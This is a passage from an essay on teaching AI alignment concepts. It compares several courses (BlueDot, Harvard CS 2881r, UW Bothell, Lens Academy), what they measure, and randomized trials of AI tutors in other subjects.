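*Week 7*, an unsigned plan for an online session on goal misgeneralization, has the same difficulty. Participants vote on claims, such as that inner alignment is a far bigger problem than outer alignment, or that adversarial training (training a model on inputs designed to make it fail) can fully solve goal misgeneralization. They then discuss their disagreements. The plan has no second vote and gives no answers, which is reasonable for open disagreements. But the group is supposed to move on quickly if everyone agrees, so a misconception that everyone shares would go unnoticed. Another question in the plan, how a base optimizer differs from a mesa-optimizer, has an answer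 and would suit peer instruction much better.

Harvard's CS 2881r, a course on AI safety and alignment, makes more use of experiments. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Boaz Barak (2025) explains that a group of students presents a small experiment at every lecture and reports any approaches that failed. Barak, who also works on alignment at OpenAI, had worried that the groups wouldn't have time to do much, but was pleasantly surprised. Students also comment on the readings before class, which he uses to see what confuses them.

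Jay Chooi, Natalia Siwek and Atticus Wang, who took the course, describe experiments that their classmate Valerio Pepe presented in the first week. Pepe asked whether training a small language model to answer well in one field would make its answers better aligned in another. He instructed the model to follow four ethical principles while writing 6,000 answers to bioethics questions, then trained it on those answers. Its alignment score on questions about environmental policy rose from 77.6 to 82.4.

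Pepe also trained the model on its own answers to ordinary prompts unrelated to ethics. Its alignment score rose from 76.6 to 87.9, which Chooi found surprising. This casts some doubt on the obvious reading of the bioethics result, because the model had written the bioethics answers too, and perhaps training on almost any of its own answers would have helped. The two experiments used different test questions and judge models, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation or rule it out.

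Only the presenting group carries out the experiment, and the 2004 demonstration study suggests that students who merely watch learn little. The rest of the class could spend two minutes writing down predictions before each set of results.

*Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (Pisan, 2026) describes an introductory AI course at the University of Washington Bothell that began with Universal Paperclips, a browser game by Frank Lantz in which the player makes as many paperclips as possible. Forty-six students played it, recorded their milestones in a shared spreadsheet, and then wrote two or three pages connecting the game to five topics, including instrumental convergence, the orthogonality thesis, and whether an agent that perfectly carries out its objective can be evil or whether its designers are responsible.

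The game should be good at teaching instrumental convergence, since players find themselves pursuing money and computing power to make paperclips. It is less suitable for correcting the misconceptions about training and desire. Like the usual paperclip story, it has no training stage. The player also wants to win, so a student who thinks that pursuing a goal requires desire will see nothing to contradict that.

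Pisan had planned for students to build a small language model from scratch, which would have shown them a training process. The team projects took up that time, leaving only an optional reading. Several students wrote in their evaluations that building the model was the part they had most wanted.

Lens Academy is a free online school that teaches about the risk of misaligned superintelligence. It argues that most other courses measure exposure, such as whether someone has read an article, when they should measure whether the person can explain an idea and apply it in a new context. Its AI tutor therefore asks students to explain ideas in their own words and helps them refine their answers.

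In *Reflections on Lens Academy*, a participant describes the course's study routine. After each chapter, students wrote down everything they could remember before looking back at the text. They then noted what confused them and which claims they doubted, and answered questions that often required them to give their reasoning. The AI tutor commented on their answers, and tests were marked against explicit rubrics.

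Recalling a text helps people remember it. In a 2006 experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, students either reread a passage or practised recalling it. The rereaders remembered more after five minutes (81% compared with 75%), but those who had practised recall remembered more after a week (56% compared with 42%).

But recall practice strengthens a student's memory of what the text claims without necessarily correcting her misconceptions. The participant's course was built around *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for a position many informed people reject. A student could reproduce its argument perfectly and still think that training has intentions. Another might understand the argument and disagree with it. A good rubric would give the second student a higher mark, and its writer has to tell the AI marker which statements are definitions or valid inferences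 and which are open to dispute.

### What the courses measured

A course can be popular, keep its students to the end and help them find jobs without correcting a single misconception. The published accounts contain a fair amount about the first three and very little about tested understanding:

| Course | Satisfaction | Completion | Tested understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, March 2024 | Core readings averaged 4.35 out of 5 | 74% attended the last learning session, 36% submitted a project | No test scores |
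| BlueDot, June 2024 | Readings for all but one session averaged above 4 | 67% attended session 8, 50% submitted a project | Self-marked exercises, no scores |
| Harvard CS 2881r, autumn 2025 | The instructor's favourable mid-term impression | Not reported | No test scores at mid-term |
| Washington Bothell, spring 2026 | Median rating of 3.8, compared with 3.9 in 2023 | Attendance at three ethics exercises fell from 44 to 39 to 36 of 46 students | No exams |
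| Lens Academy | One participant's praise | First group of 20 students, completion not reported | AI-marked tests, scores not reported |

Student satisfaction is a poor guide to how much students learn. Louis Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned Harvard physics students to a lecture or an active class on the same material. Students in the active class scored nearly half a standard deviation higher on a test but felt they had learned less. A course that switched to the methods above might get lower ratings even though its students learned more.

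BlueDot's completion figures are impressive for a free online course, and higher than those of its 2023 course, in which 17% submitted a project. Projects also show that people can apply what they learned. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that judges rated 56% of the June projects as high-quality, which means that 28% of participants submitted a high-quality project. But someone can write a good project on one technique and still misunderstand how training produces goals.

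Jones says the staff judged participants' understanding "subjectively", from interviews, exercises, discussions and projects. Most interviewees could recall the gist of the main techniques. The session "What is AI alignment?" was the weak point, and the only one whose readings didn't average above 4. The staff also thought it did worse at meeting its learning objectives, and that those objectives weren't very clear. Participants would have met the basic definitions in this session, so a short test before and after it would have been especially useful.

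The 2022 version of the course accepted 342 people, of whom 18 already worked on AI safety. The organisers found that by early 2024, 123 of the 342 (36%) were doing so more or less full-time. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had already said they wanted to enter the field. The organisers thought that most of the other 20 wouldn't be working in it without the course. They may be right, but they had no comparison group, and AI safety also offered many more jobs in 2024 than in 2022.

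More recently, BlueDot Impact has advertised that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. This figure isn't comparable with the 36%, because it counts only graduates and covers a shorter period, and BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role. Neither figure measures understanding, since an employer may hire a good programmer who has several misconceptions about alignment, and most people who understand alignment well will never work on it.

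Pisan makes no claims about learning. He removed exams from the course because AI can do much of students' other work, and he wanted to grade what it couldn't secretly write for them. When he asked students to design a fair grading policy for such a course, nearly all the groups whose proposed weightings were recorded reinstated some form of supervised, handwritten or oral test. Such tests would also suit alignment teaching, because an essay on instrumental convergence is weak evidence of understanding if a chatbot could have written it, whereas a student who explains the coin result aloud has to answer follow-up questions.

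### AI tutors in other subjects

An AI tutor could ask every student for a reason and respond to her particular mistake, which a lecturer with 200 students can't do. Four large randomised trials reported in 2026 tested AI tools in other subjects, and their results point in different directions:

- Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, encouraged instructors in applied science and mathematics to design whatever AI tools they thought would help their own classes.
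- Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, studied a tutor that the University of Maryland built into courses in several disciplines.
- Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, gave middle school pupils who were behind in maths the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo.
- Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, reports on teachers who used Google's Gemini in maths lessons for eight weeks.

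| Trial | Students | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 7,200 | +0.26 to +0.32 on supervised exams |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,379 | −0.37 on final grades, among sections of the same course |
| Oreopoulos and Low | 18 schools | +0.06 to +0.08 on maths tests over a school year |
| Ghahramani | 1,763 | +0.26 on a maths test |

The estimates are uncertain. The lower estimate from Li and colleagues has a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.51. Across all courses in the Maryland trial, the drop in grades was 0.29, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The effect in Sierra Leone was significant (p = 0.029), but the trial had only 48 classrooms, according to its technical report, *Teaching with Gemini* (2026).

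The differences may be due to what the tool replaced. At Maryland, access to the tutor reduced students' activity on the course website by 0.90 standard deviations, which suggests that some used the tutor instead of the existing exercises. In Sierra Leone, teachers planned the lessons and led the discussions, and Gemini gave direct solutions in only 2% of its messages. In the study by Li and colleagues, many instructors also made students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before getting an answer. That trial was too small to show which designs worked, and it included simulations and role-play as well as tutors.

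Students also have to use the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low found that 96% of students tried Khanmigo, but the typical student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The gains were about what researchers would expect from practice on Khan Academy without AI. A student with a misconception has even less reason to ask for help, because she doesn't know she needs it.

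*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a small trial that Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi ran with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. When a pupil's answer to a diagnostic question revealed a misconception, the platform opened a chat in which a human tutor either wrote the messages alone or checked messages drafted by an AI. Pupils then solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics after the AI-drafted chats and 60.7% after the human-written ones. The trial was exploratory, but it is the closest of these studies to what an alignment teacher needs, because it responded to specific misconceptions and tested pupils on new problems.

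Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, also conclude that an AI tutor's value depends on a structure that turns mistakes into chances to learn. Pupils did best on a delayed test when the tutor was part of a routine that required three correct answers in a row. The gains were only marginally significant and mostly limited to material the pupils had practised.

An alignment course could copy the British design, using the question about the delivery robot. If a student chose B, because a machine has no desires, the tutor would immediately start a chat about the satnav. It would ask her to predict what the satnav does when a road is closed, and then what the robot does when the lamp hangs elsewhere. It would not tell her the answer until she had given a reason.

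AI tutors have a particular difficulty teaching alignment because they are themselves examples of the subject. A tutor that says "I have no desires, so I can't pursue goals of my own" is teaching one of the misconceptions the course is trying to correct. A course should check a tutor's transcripts for such remarks before relying on it for this topic.

### Trials of alignment teaching

There appears to be no published controlled trial of a method for teaching alignment concepts. Field's experiment with short readings comes closest, since he assigned people to texts at random, but he measured whether experts became more worried, not whether they understood more. Studies of general AI literacy courses seldom have a comparison group either. A typical example is *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026), which surveyed one class about their confidence before and after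 the course and does not treat the answers as proof that the teaching worked.

Small classes are one obstacle to measuring these effects. With 46 students split into two equal groups, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.83 standard deviations, which is far larger than most of the effects above. In the demonstration study, 30% of students who made a prediction could explain the result, compared with 24% of those who only watched. Detecting a difference of that size with a single question would take about 850 people in each group, though a longer test would need fewer.

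A large course provider could manage that. More than 10,000 people have taken BlueDot Impact's courses, according to its *About us* page. BlueDot could randomly assign discussion groups either to write down a prediction before they see the coin result or only to watch, then send everyone the wildlife camera question a month later.
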